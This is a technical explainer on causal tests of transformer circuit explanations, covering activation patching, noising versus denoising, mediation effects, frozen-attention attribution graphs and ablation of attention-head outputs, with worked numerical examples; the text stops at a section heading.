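# Causal Tests of Transformer Circuit Explanations When Attention Carries the Computation

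## How attention moves information, and what a causal test measures

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of restating them as algorithms a person can follow. Such work can yield a circuit explanation, an account of which parts of a transformer produce a particular behaviour and how those parts pass information to one another.

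A circuit explanation is a set of causal claims, so researchers test it by altering a quantity inside the network during a run and measuring how the output changes. Many of these tests work less well on attention, the operation that carries information from one position in the text to another. An attention head selects positions to read from and copies information from them. A test that disturbs only the copying, or both together, can fail to show why the head read from the position it did. In some behaviours, that selection is most of the computation.

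### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

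Much circuit work relies on the description of this architecture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper treats the running vector at each position, called the residual stream, as a communication channel. Each head and each MLP reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier components have written. A component can read what another wrote many layers before, unless something in between has erased it. Each head reads from and writes to small subspaces of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so two heads can write to the same stream without disturbing each other's signal.

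MLPs don't move information between positions, so if the prediction at the last token depends on a name forty tokens earlier, an attention head or a chain of heads moved that information there.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Write xⱼ for the residual stream vector at position j, as one particular head receives it. The head multiplies each xⱼ by a matrix W_V to get a value vector. At a destination position i it takes a weighted average of the value vectors at that position and all earlier ones, multiplies the average by a second matrix W_O, and adds the result to the stream. The two matrices act one after the other, so they merge into a single matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, and the head's output is

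hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_OV · xⱼ

The weights Aᵢⱼ are the head's attention pattern. For a given destination they are positive and sum to one, and they come from a separate calculation. The head computes a query vector W_Q xᵢ at the destination and a key vector W_K xⱼ at each source, and takes their dot product. With W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, this attention score is

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ · W_QK · xⱼ

The attention score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the key-side vector when the query-side vector is fixed, and vice versa. A softmax over the source positions converts the scores into weights. Elhage and colleagues call the part of the head that computes scores the QK circuit and the part that maps source vectors to output the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines which source positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from them.

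Suppose a head at the end of a sentence attends to just two names, Mary with a score of 2 and John with a score of 0. The softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the head writes mostly Mary's vector into the residual stream. If an earlier component changes the query so that the two scores swap, the head writes mostly John's vector, although nothing at either name's position has changed and the OV circuit treats each name exactly as before.

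An earlier head can influence a later one by changing its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition, and note that two heads joined through values behave like one "virtual" head, because their two movements of information combine into one. Q- and K-composition can't be reduced this way because they change the attention pattern itself. This is also why analysts often freeze attention, holding the patterns at their recorded values. In a model with only attention layers, and with normalisation set aside, the logits then become a linear function of the input tokens.

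Real models depart from the two formulas in small ways. Many normalise the stream before a head reads it, and Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the widely used rotary position embeddings make the query and key maps depend on position. The softmax divides a fixed total of attention among source positions, so the weight on Mary can fall because John's score rose, even if Mary's own score is unchanged.

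### Features and circuits

A vector of several hundred numbers has no labels to show what it represents. A single neuron, which is one coordinate inside an MLP, can respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space that they interpret as one concept. For example, one feature in the work of Kamath and colleagues is active on names of aunts and uncles.

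To find features, researchers usually train an auxiliary network. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Its encoder estimates how strongly each feature is active, and its decoder weights hold the directions. A transcoder is similar, but it reproduces an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It can therefore replace the MLP, using sparsely active features instead of neurons. Like the MLP, it processes each position separately, so one transcoder feature can influence another at a different position only through attention heads.

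A circuit is the subgraph of a model's forward pass that is responsible for a behaviour. The graph's nodes are components, and its edges connect one component's output to another's input. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe circuits as features linked by weights. Other researchers use whole heads and MLPs as nodes, which gives a coarser description but requires no auxiliary network.

### The indirect object task

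*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), the standard test case for circuit methods. In its example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next token is "Mary". The subject (S), John, occurs twice, at positions called S1 and S2, and the indirect object (IO), Mary, occurs once. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and items, and studied how GPT-2 small completes them. GPT-2 small is a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

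Across 100,000 prompts, the model preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% for the same model, probably because a third token can outrank both names. The paper describes the task as appealing because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and results can be compared with an existing account of the mechanism.

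In that account, 26 heads in seven classes perform most of the computation. Duplicate token heads, active at S2, detect that John has appeared before. S-inhibition heads, a central link in the circuit, carry this signal to the last position, where they write into the queries of the name mover heads and so lower those heads' attention to John. The name movers attend to Mary instead and copy her name towards the output.

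*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists circuits that researchers have found by hand for many other behaviours, including greater-than comparison, acronym prediction and subject-verb agreement. Researchers still use IOI, however. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) ran it on the newer models Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B as well as on GPT-2 small.

### Activation patching

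The basic causal test is activation patching, also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation. It takes three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt that elicits the behaviour, and in the corrupted run it processes a matched prompt that does not. The third run repeats one of these, but the experimenter overwrites a chosen activation, such as one head's output, with its value from the other run. The model then recomputes everything downstream.

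Overwriting a component's activation with its value from a matched prompt (patching) is more selective than deleting the component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations on this prompt encode that the text is English, that it concerns a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Deleting a component damages the output if the component helps represent or use any of these facts. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation changes only the language.

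Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of patching a component n as a difference between two outputs:

effect(n) = L(run with n patched) − L(same run without the patch)

Here L is a number that summarises the behaviour. For IOI it is usually the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averages 3.56 for GPT-2 small on clean prompts. When a corrupted value is patched into the clean run, a helpful component has a negative effect. For patches from the clean run into the corrupted run, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the effect by the difference in L between the two runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.

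The logit difference has two advantages over the probability of the right answer. It doesn't change when a head raises the logits of all names equally, and it is close to linear in what each component adds to the stream. Adding 2 to a logit, by contrast, can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda found that a sweep using probability missed head 10 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small, which lowers the correct name's logit. The correct name's average probability in the corrupted run was already only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. The logit difference can also mislead. A patch that only damages the model will lower the logit of its confident wrong answer in the corrupted run, which looks like partial recovery, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

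A patching experiment can only locate components that handle the difference between the two prompts. For IOI there are several corrupted prompts to choose from, and each isolates something else:

| Change to the clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the second "John" with "Mary" | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
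| Exchange the two names throughout | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | Which name is the indirect object, with its position fixed |
| Use three unrelated names | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to | Everything the task needs, including the fact that a name repeats |

The first of these prompts is identical to the clean one up to the name in the second clause. GPT-2 attends only backwards, so every activation at the first two names is the same in both runs, and a name mover at the end of the sentence receives the same value vectors from them. If it copies something different from them, its attention weights must have changed. In the prompt with three unrelated names, both the weights and the values change.

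The choice of corruption also affects which heads a sweep finds. When Zhang and Nanda replaced only the second "John", patching with the logit difference detected one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the names in the first clause, almost every variant of the method found all three. They tentatively suggest that the second corruption changes the values of the names, and so reveals where the model processes those values.

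### Necessity and sufficiency

Noising means patching a corrupted value into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, it depended on the original value in that run, so noising provides evidence about necessity. Denoising means patching a clean value into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, restoring that value was enough even though everything else started out corrupted, so denoising provides evidence about sufficiency.

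Noising and denoising can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that fires only if A and B both do. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either restores the behaviour, and noising either alone leaves it intact. Heads that depend on one another in series tend to resemble the first case, and redundant heads working in parallel tend to resemble the second.

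A component can be sufficient in this sense without doing the whole computation. In another of their toy examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its clean value already includes the effect of everything upstream. Denoising the head alone has no effect, even though the head contributes just as much to the behaviour.

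Noising can also miss a cause when a backup would take its place, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so removing her throw changes nothing even though it was the cause. Similarly, GPT-2 small has "backup" name mover heads that take over when the ordinary ones fail. Under noising, the backups scored 0.74 and the ordinary name movers 0.14. When the researchers also held components downstream of the patch at their clean values, so that nothing could compensate, the order reversed, with the ordinary name movers scoring 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

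The effect of patching a component can't in general be inferred from the effect of deleting it, or vice versa. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) compares the two in a simplified model. The effect of patching depends on how much the component's value differs between the two prompts, while the effect of deletion depends on its value on one of them. Neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions.

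### Total, direct and indirect effects

The effect of an input on a model's output can be drawn as a diagram with three nodes: the input, a component inside the model, and the output. One arrow runs from the input to the component and another from the component to the output. A third runs from the input to the output and represents every route that avoids the component. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this diagram from causal inference to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In the textbook example from causal inference, a drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease.

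The total effect of changing an input is the change in output when every component responds. The direct effect is the change in output when the input changes but one component is held at its old value. The indirect effect is the change in output when the input stays the same and only that component is set to the value it would have had under the new input. Vig and colleagues used the prompt "The nurse said that" and measured the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio from about 0.14 to about 13.1, and this change is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and inserted the neuron's value from the "man" prompt. This procedure is called activation patching, and it measures the input's indirect effect through the patched component.

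Circuit researchers also apply the terms total, direct and indirect effect inside the model, with a head as the first node, a later head as the second and the logits as the third. The total effect of patching the first head is the resulting change in the logits by all routes. The direct effect travels along the residual stream without passing through another head, and the indirect effect passes through the later head, perhaps by changing its attention pattern. An S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit acts mainly indirectly. Kramár and colleagues note that a component's direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs and nearly cancel.

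In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In a transformer they may not, though Vig and colleagues found that they approximately did for gender bias. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total effect is the sum of a pure indirect effect, a pure direct effect and an interaction, which measures how much the component's influence depends on the state of the rest of the model. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, while noising measures that effect plus the interaction. Papers have used the name "natural indirect effect" for both quantities, as *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) makes clear, so readers have to check whether a paper used denoising or noising.

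The interaction shrinks when the two prompts are similar, which would explain the result on gender bias, where some prompt pairs differed by a single pronoun. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by noising and again by denoising. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.919 when the corruption swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated ones. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell to 0.15.

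Attention easily produces such interactions because a head's output is a weight multiplied by a value. Suppose the weight and value are both 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, and an upstream head affects only the weight. Restoring the upstream head in the corrupted run gives 1 × 0, so nothing is recovered. Corrupting it in the clean run gives 0 × 1, so the whole output is lost. The pure indirect effect is 0 and the interaction is 1, so a denoising sweep would miss the upstream head even though it determines where the later head attends.

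## Editing features while attention is held fixed

A head's output is an attention weight multiplied by a value, and an upstream edit can change both. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) simplified the analysis by recording a model's attention patterns on a prompt and treating them as constants. This let them draw an attribution graph, which shows the features active on one prompt and each feature's linear effect on later features. They then tested the graphs by editing features, again with the attention patterns fixed. Such a test can confirm that one feature affects another through the heads' OV circuits, but it can't detect a feature that acts by changing the attention patterns.

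### Building an attribution graph

The construction starts with the MLPs, whose nonlinearity makes it hard to say how much one feature contributes to another. Ameisen and colleagues replaced them with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A feature's activation is

a = JumpReLU(e · x)

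where x is the residual stream vector, e is the feature's encoder vector, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The researchers trained these transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 10 million and 30 million features respectively. In the largest versions, an average of 88 and 235 features are active on each token.

A transcoder only approximates the MLPs. When the transcoder replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, an outside replication by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a token accuracy of 59% for a similar transcoder on GPT-2 small.

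For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a closer copy of the model, called the local replacement model. They add the transcoder's error at each layer and position back in as a constant, and they freeze the attention patterns and the denominators used in normalisation. On that prompt, the copy reproduces every activation and logit of the original model exactly. If an activation is changed, the copy can still diverge from the original, because the error terms and frozen values stay fixed. They compare this to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and less so further away.

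The only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model is the threshold on each feature. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, which are token embeddings, other features and error terms. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w adds up every linear path from s to t. Suppose s is active at position j and t at position i. Apart from a fixed normalisation factor, a path through a single head contributes

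Aᵢⱼ · (eₜ · W_OV dₛ)

to w. Here dₛ is the source's decoder vector, the direction it writes in, and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. Paths through several heads multiply several such steps. The attention weight Aᵢⱼ enters as a fixed number and W_QK doesn't appear at all, so no edge can represent a feature's influence on an attention score.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. By default, this pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. They then manually group features with similar roles into "supernodes".

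In one of their examples, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initials, and from those to features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The authors suspect it acts mainly on attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

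### The case for freezing

When attention is recomputed after an edit, the effect of one feature on another depends on how much the experimenter changes the first feature and on which other features are active, because attention scores are bilinear and pass through a softmax. Freezing attention removes this dependence, so each edge has one exact value, and a single backward pass from a target node gives all of its incoming edges.

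*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source implementation of the frozen-attention method for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The paper compares the method with two alternatives: ablating features (setting them to zero) one at a time, which takes a forward pass for each, and gradient-based estimates, which are faster but less accurate. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that building a frozen-attention graph took seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

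Freezing attention also lets an analyst first work out what the model does with the information its heads deliver, and then separately ask why the heads attended where they did. This works well when the first question is the interesting one. Goodfire, for example, chose the greater-than task for its replication because the known circuit relies heavily on MLPs. In that task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year.

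The same choice has a drawback. Hanna and colleagues, who developed the method, acknowledge that transcoder circuits "often fail to capture features relevant to attention".

### Constrained patching

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model may work differently. To check, Ameisen and colleagues edit features in the original model with a procedure they call constrained patching:

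1. Choose a feature or supernode and a range of layers.
2. Change its activation, often to the negative of its original value, and work out what the MLP outputs in that range become when only this contribution changes.
3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at those values and run the model onwards from the last layer of the range.
4. Keep all attention patterns at their values from the unperturbed run.

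Step 3 prevents double counting. A cross-layer feature in layer 1 may write to layers 2 and 3, but in the original model the change in layer 2 may itself cause part of the change in layer 3. Adding both changes by hand and also letting layer 3 respond to layer 2 would count that part twice. But this step also keeps features inside the range from responding, so a range that covers the whole model would test nothing.

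Another method, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range and so includes their reactions to the edit, but it accumulates transcoder errors. Circuit-tracer uses iterative patching by default and offers constrained patching as an option. A paper needs to state both whether later features respond and whether attention patterns respond, because these are separate choices.

The addition problem 36+59 shows what constrained patching can establish. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers inhibited the features for the final 6 in 36, the last-digit path weakened, the size paths stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 is the last digit it would get by adding 9 to 9. The same reasoning predicts 92 when the features for the final 9 in 59 are inhibited, because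 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

When attention is held fixed, an experiment confirms part of a graph automatically. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises the logit of a token. An experimenter inhibits A and observes that B weakens. The graph's edge from A to B was computed from A's decoder, the heads' OV matrices, the recorded attention weights and B's encoder, and the experiment combines the same quantities in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore write that direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen. If the patching range ends at the layer where B reads, confirmation is guaranteed. The more informative result is whether C and the token's logit respond as predicted, because those effects have to pass through the original model's MLPs.

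The authors also measured agreement across whole graphs. They first computed the influence of each node on every other along all paths. To do this they took the absolute values of the edges, scaled the inputs to each node to sum to 1, and added up the powers of the resulting matrix M:

influence = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

They then ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how much each downstream feature changed. The Spearman correlation between influence and ablation effect, which compares only rankings, was 0.72, so the graphs predict fairly well which effects are large. But the comparison ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, and it includes direct interactions, which freezing nearly guarantees the graphs will predict correctly.

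A stricter test compared how the same perturbations changed activations in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and the normalised mean squared error was about 0.4. The errors compounded over later layers. The local replacement model predicted the size of the changes less accurately than their direction, perhaps because it also freezes normalisation.

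Neither result measures how much of the features' effect is missed by freezing attention. Constrained patching keeps the attention patterns fixed, and in the stricter test the authors also froze them in the original model. A feature that acted only through attention patterns would not lower either number, because its effect would be missing from both sides of the comparison.

The tests in the individual case studies are even more lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturb several features at once and report the layer range with the largest effect. They describe the resulting validation as "very coarse".

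### What a frozen pattern leaves out

A small example shows how large the missing part can be. A head reads two positions, with attention scores of 2 and 0. Attending only to the first position would add 3 to the logit difference, and attending only to the second would subtract 1. The softmax weights are 0.881 and 0.119, so the head contributes 0.881 × 3 − 0.119 × 1 ≈ 2.523.

Now suppose that removing a feature at the first position lowers that position's score from 2 to 0 and its write from 3 to 2. The two scores are now equal, so each position gets half of the attention. The measured effect depends on which of these changes the experiment allows:

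| What the experiment allows to change | Weights | Writes | Head's contribution | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.881, 0.119 | +3, −1 | 2.523 | |
| Writes only (frozen attention) | 0.881, 0.119 | +2, −1 | 1.642 | −0.881 |
| Attention pattern only | 0.5, 0.5 | +3, −1 | 1.000 | −1.523 |
| Both (live attention) | 0.5, 0.5 | +2, −1 | 0.500 | −2.023 |

The effect in the frozen test is 44% of the full effect. The two partial effects add up to −2.404, which is larger in magnitude than the full drop by 0.381. They overlap because the weaker write at the first position causes a smaller drop once some of the head's attention has moved elsewhere.

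The same accounting holds for any head. Write uⱼ = W_OV · xⱼ for what the head would write if it attended only to position j, and Aⱼ for its weight on that position. An edit changes these to uⱼ + Δuⱼ and Aⱼ + ΔAⱼ. The new output is the sum of (Aⱼ + ΔAⱼ)(uⱼ + Δuⱼ) over all positions. Multiplying out and subtracting the old output gives

Δh = Σⱼ Aⱼ Δuⱼ + Σⱼ ΔAⱼ uⱼ + Σⱼ ΔAⱼ Δuⱼ

The first term is the value effect (−0.881 in the example), the second is the pattern effect (−1.523) and the third is their interaction (+0.381). The identity is exact for edits of any size at any number of positions. However, it describes only the change in one head's output, which later layers may amplify or cancel.

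Freezing attention sets every ΔAⱼ to zero, which leaves only the value effect. Because the attention weights sum to one, the ΔAⱼ sum to zero, so the pattern effect depends only on differences between the positions' writes and vanishes when the writes are equal. In the example, 0.381 of the attention moves between two positions whose writes differ by 4, so the pattern effect is 1.523.

The value effect can have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. Suppose that removing the feature lowers the score as before but raises the first position's write from 3 to 3.5. The frozen effect is then +0.440, so the feature seems to work against the answer. With live attention, removing the feature lowers the head's contribution from 2.523 to 1.250, so the feature supports the answer. If the feature affects only the score, the frozen effect is zero.

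The interaction also makes it ambiguous how much of an effect is due to attention. Changing the write causes a drop of 0.881 under the old pattern but only 0.5 under the new one. An experimenter can avoid choosing arbitrarily between these values by measuring the pattern effect separately, for instance by inserting a recorded pattern while leaving the values alone (pattern replay), and reporting the interaction as its own term.

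### Missing attention without freezing it

A test can let every attention pattern change and still miss what attention does, for example if it patches the residual stream at a single position while later heads read from others. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied why the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often uses a word that the prompt forbids, such as "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Rana ran the model on 250 prompts with and without the prohibition, then patched the run with the prohibition by replacing the residual stream at the final position, one layer at a time, with its value from the run without it.

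Patching at the final position in layers 0 to 17 changed the probability of the forbidden word by less than 0.01. These layers may still play a part in processing the prohibition because, as Rana points out, later layers can read the instruction from other positions. Early layers may, for example, mark the forbidden word at its own position so that a head in layer 20 can find it. A patch at the final position in layer 10 does not change that mark or the keys and values that the later head reads.

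Where the model had obeyed the prohibition, the same patch raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. By these layers the information has reached the final position, but the patch doesn't show which heads moved it there or why they attended to the instruction. Layer 27 is the last layer, so a patch there replaces everything the model uses to compute the next token. It therefore restores the output of the run without the prohibition by construction, much as constrained patching confirms direct edges.

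An experiment's result can also include an effect that passes through attention without showing that it does. Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen-3 models complete rhyming couplets. In their account, features that become active near the end of the second line cause heads to attend to the end of the first and bring over the sound that the second line has to rhyme with.

To test this, the researchers set the near-end-of-line features to −5 times their normal values and let attention change in response. On couplets that the models had originally rhymed correctly, rhyming accuracy fell below 20% in all models above 0.6 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the features matter for rhyming, but accuracy would also fall if they promoted rhyming words through the MLPs without influencing attention. When the researchers instead suppressed "end of line" features at the end of the first line,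 accuracy again fell below 20%. They attribute this second result to the heads' keys and the first to the queries, but the accuracy figures alone can't distinguish the two.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore tested attention directly. They found the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line dropped most when they suppressed the near-end-of-line features. Then, without editing the features, they redirected these heads' attention from the end of the first line to the start of the prompt. Rhyming accuracy fell far below its original level but remained 20–30% higher than when they suppressed the features directly. The attention of these five heads accounts for part of the effect. The rest could come from other heads, or from a route that doesn't involve attention patterns.

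### Two behaviours the graphs don't explain

Ameisen and colleagues describe two prompts for which a circuit explanation with frozen attention leaves out the main step. The first is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". Small attention-only transformers do this with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Here, the head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", which followed the first "Aunt".

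The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has direct edges from features for the token "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the "Sally" logit. In effect, it attributes the prediction to the earlier occurrence of "Sally". It leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is why the model chose that name. Earlier methods could find this match, and the authors concede that this case might count as a regression.

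The three-term identity shows why editing a feature while attention is held fixed wouldn't help. Suppose a feature at the position of "Sally" records that the previous token was "Aunt", and the induction head uses this feature in its key but doesn't copy it. Removing the feature then changes the attention score but not what the head writes from that position. The value effect is zero, even if the model no longer predicts "Sally" when attention is recomputed.

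The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". In the graph, the answer comes from a feature active on tokens following "(B)", a direct path from the token "B", and features that promote saying "B". None of this explains how the model identified 1945 as the right year, or how that led it to the letter B.

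The researchers found three features that seem to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that they play a crucial role. They guessed that the features influence where later heads attend, but stress that this involves "significant conjecture". The model might instead tag "B" and "1945" with a shared label and use that label to attend directly to the letter.

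The induction case is less troubling because researchers already knew how induction heads work and could fill in the missing step. They had no such account of the multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention wasn't central, but they report many prompts on which this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". Kamath and colleagues later explained both cases by attributing the attention scores to features.

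### Frozen attention in 2026

Researchers still freeze attention, both to build graphs and to test them. Hanna and Ameisen froze it when they built their graphs but let it change in their couplet experiments. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, froze it in their interventions as well, and described the result as a "controlled estimand", a quantity they deliberately chose to measure.

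They studied software that lets a language model remember facts about a user between conversations. The model performs three operations: it extracts facts from a conversation (Write), decides whether to add, update, delete or leave a stored fact (Manage), and answers questions from the stored facts (Read). For each operation, the researchers ablated the ten most recurrent features in its circuit and measured the change in the probability of the model's top prediction. They compared this with the change from ablating random features in the same layers.

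In the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, the difference was 0.259 for Manage, but the differences for Write (0.004) and Read (0.012) were not distinguishable from zero. In the 4-billion-parameter model, all three differences were large, at 0.417 for Manage, 0.697 for Write and 0.374 for Read. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can make decisions about memories before they can reliably extract or use the facts in them.

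The evidence for Manage is stronger than the evidence against Write and Read. A clear effect under frozen attention means that the features can affect the output without changing any attention pattern, but the absence of an effect doesn't rule out a route through those patterns. Mao and colleagues therefore define "no detectable signal" as no detectable contribution within the MLP pathway they traced.

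Holding attention fixed matters for the conclusion because extracting a fact from a conversation, or answering from a stored one, requires heads to attend to the fact in the prompt. The smallest model still answered 34% of the questions correctly, so it may have features that direct its heads to the right fact. If those features did nothing else, ablating them with attention frozen would have had no effect. Repeating the Write and Read ablations with attention recomputed would test this directly.

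## Patching and ablating the outputs of attention heads

A head's output depends on both its attention pattern and its values, so replacing the whole output captures the effects that feature edits with frozen attention miss. Researchers therefore often patch head outputs first to find the heads a behaviour depends on. The results depend on the replacement vector and on how later components respond to it, and they are meaningless if the code contains a common mistake.

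### The procedure

The procedure is activation patching applied to one head at a time. The experimenter stores every head's output in both runs, then replaces one head's output in one run with its output from the other, at one token position or at all of them. Later layers then recompute, including their attention patterns, and the experimenter averages the change in the logit difference over many prompt pairs.

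GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a sweep that patches all positions at once takes 144 runs per prompt pair. Patching each position separately multiplies the number of runs by the number of tokens in the prompt, but it shows at which tokens a head's output matters. The patched position is the one the head writes to, so a patch at the last token changes what the head adds there without changing the positions it reads from. The two prompts must align token by token, or the patch will insert a vector from a different part of the sentence.

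### What to put in place of the output

The simplest way to ablate a head is to replace its output with zeros, which requires no second prompt. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results on IOI. They suggest that later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset, so removing that average disrupts computations unrelated to the task.

Mean ablation keeps that offset by replacing the head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits each output into this average and a deviation from it. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes both, so the choice of reference set determines what mean ablation removes. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would still carry the information that a name repeats. To remove that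 information, Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. They averaged separately for each sentence template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

The third option is the head's output on a matched prompt, as in the procedure above. Some studies instead use its output on a randomly chosen prompt, which is usually called resample ablation.

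| Replacement | What it removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | The whole output, including its constant part | Can put the model in a state that no prompt produces |
| Mean over a reference set | Whatever varies across the set | Depends on the set, and the average may match no real prompt |
| Output on a matched prompt | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Misses heads that handle what the prompts share |

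Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6%, while mean ablation of the same heads lowered it by 36.3%. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

In other cases zero ablation has an effect of its own. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. The logit of the correct answer rose on some tokens, even though the head had been raising that logit. Only the final normalisation follows this head, and it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's length. Zeroing the head shortened the stream, so the normalisation scaled up everything else in it.

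Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all of these replacements on one scale. Suppose a component's activation is a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one. With m as the midpoint of the two, setting the activation to v amounts to a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The clean value has a dose of +1, the corrupted value −1, and their midpoint 0. If the clean value a is 3 and the corrupted value a′ is 1, setting the activation to zero is a dose of −2, which goes past the corrupted value. If the two values are 2.1 and 1.9, setting it to zero is a dose of −20. An experimenter who zeroes a component across a dataset therefore applies doses that they didn't choose and that vary between prompt pairs. The scale is exact only for single numbers, such as a neuron's activation. A head's output is a vector, and zero usually doesn't lie on the line through its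 two values.

### Patching before the output projection

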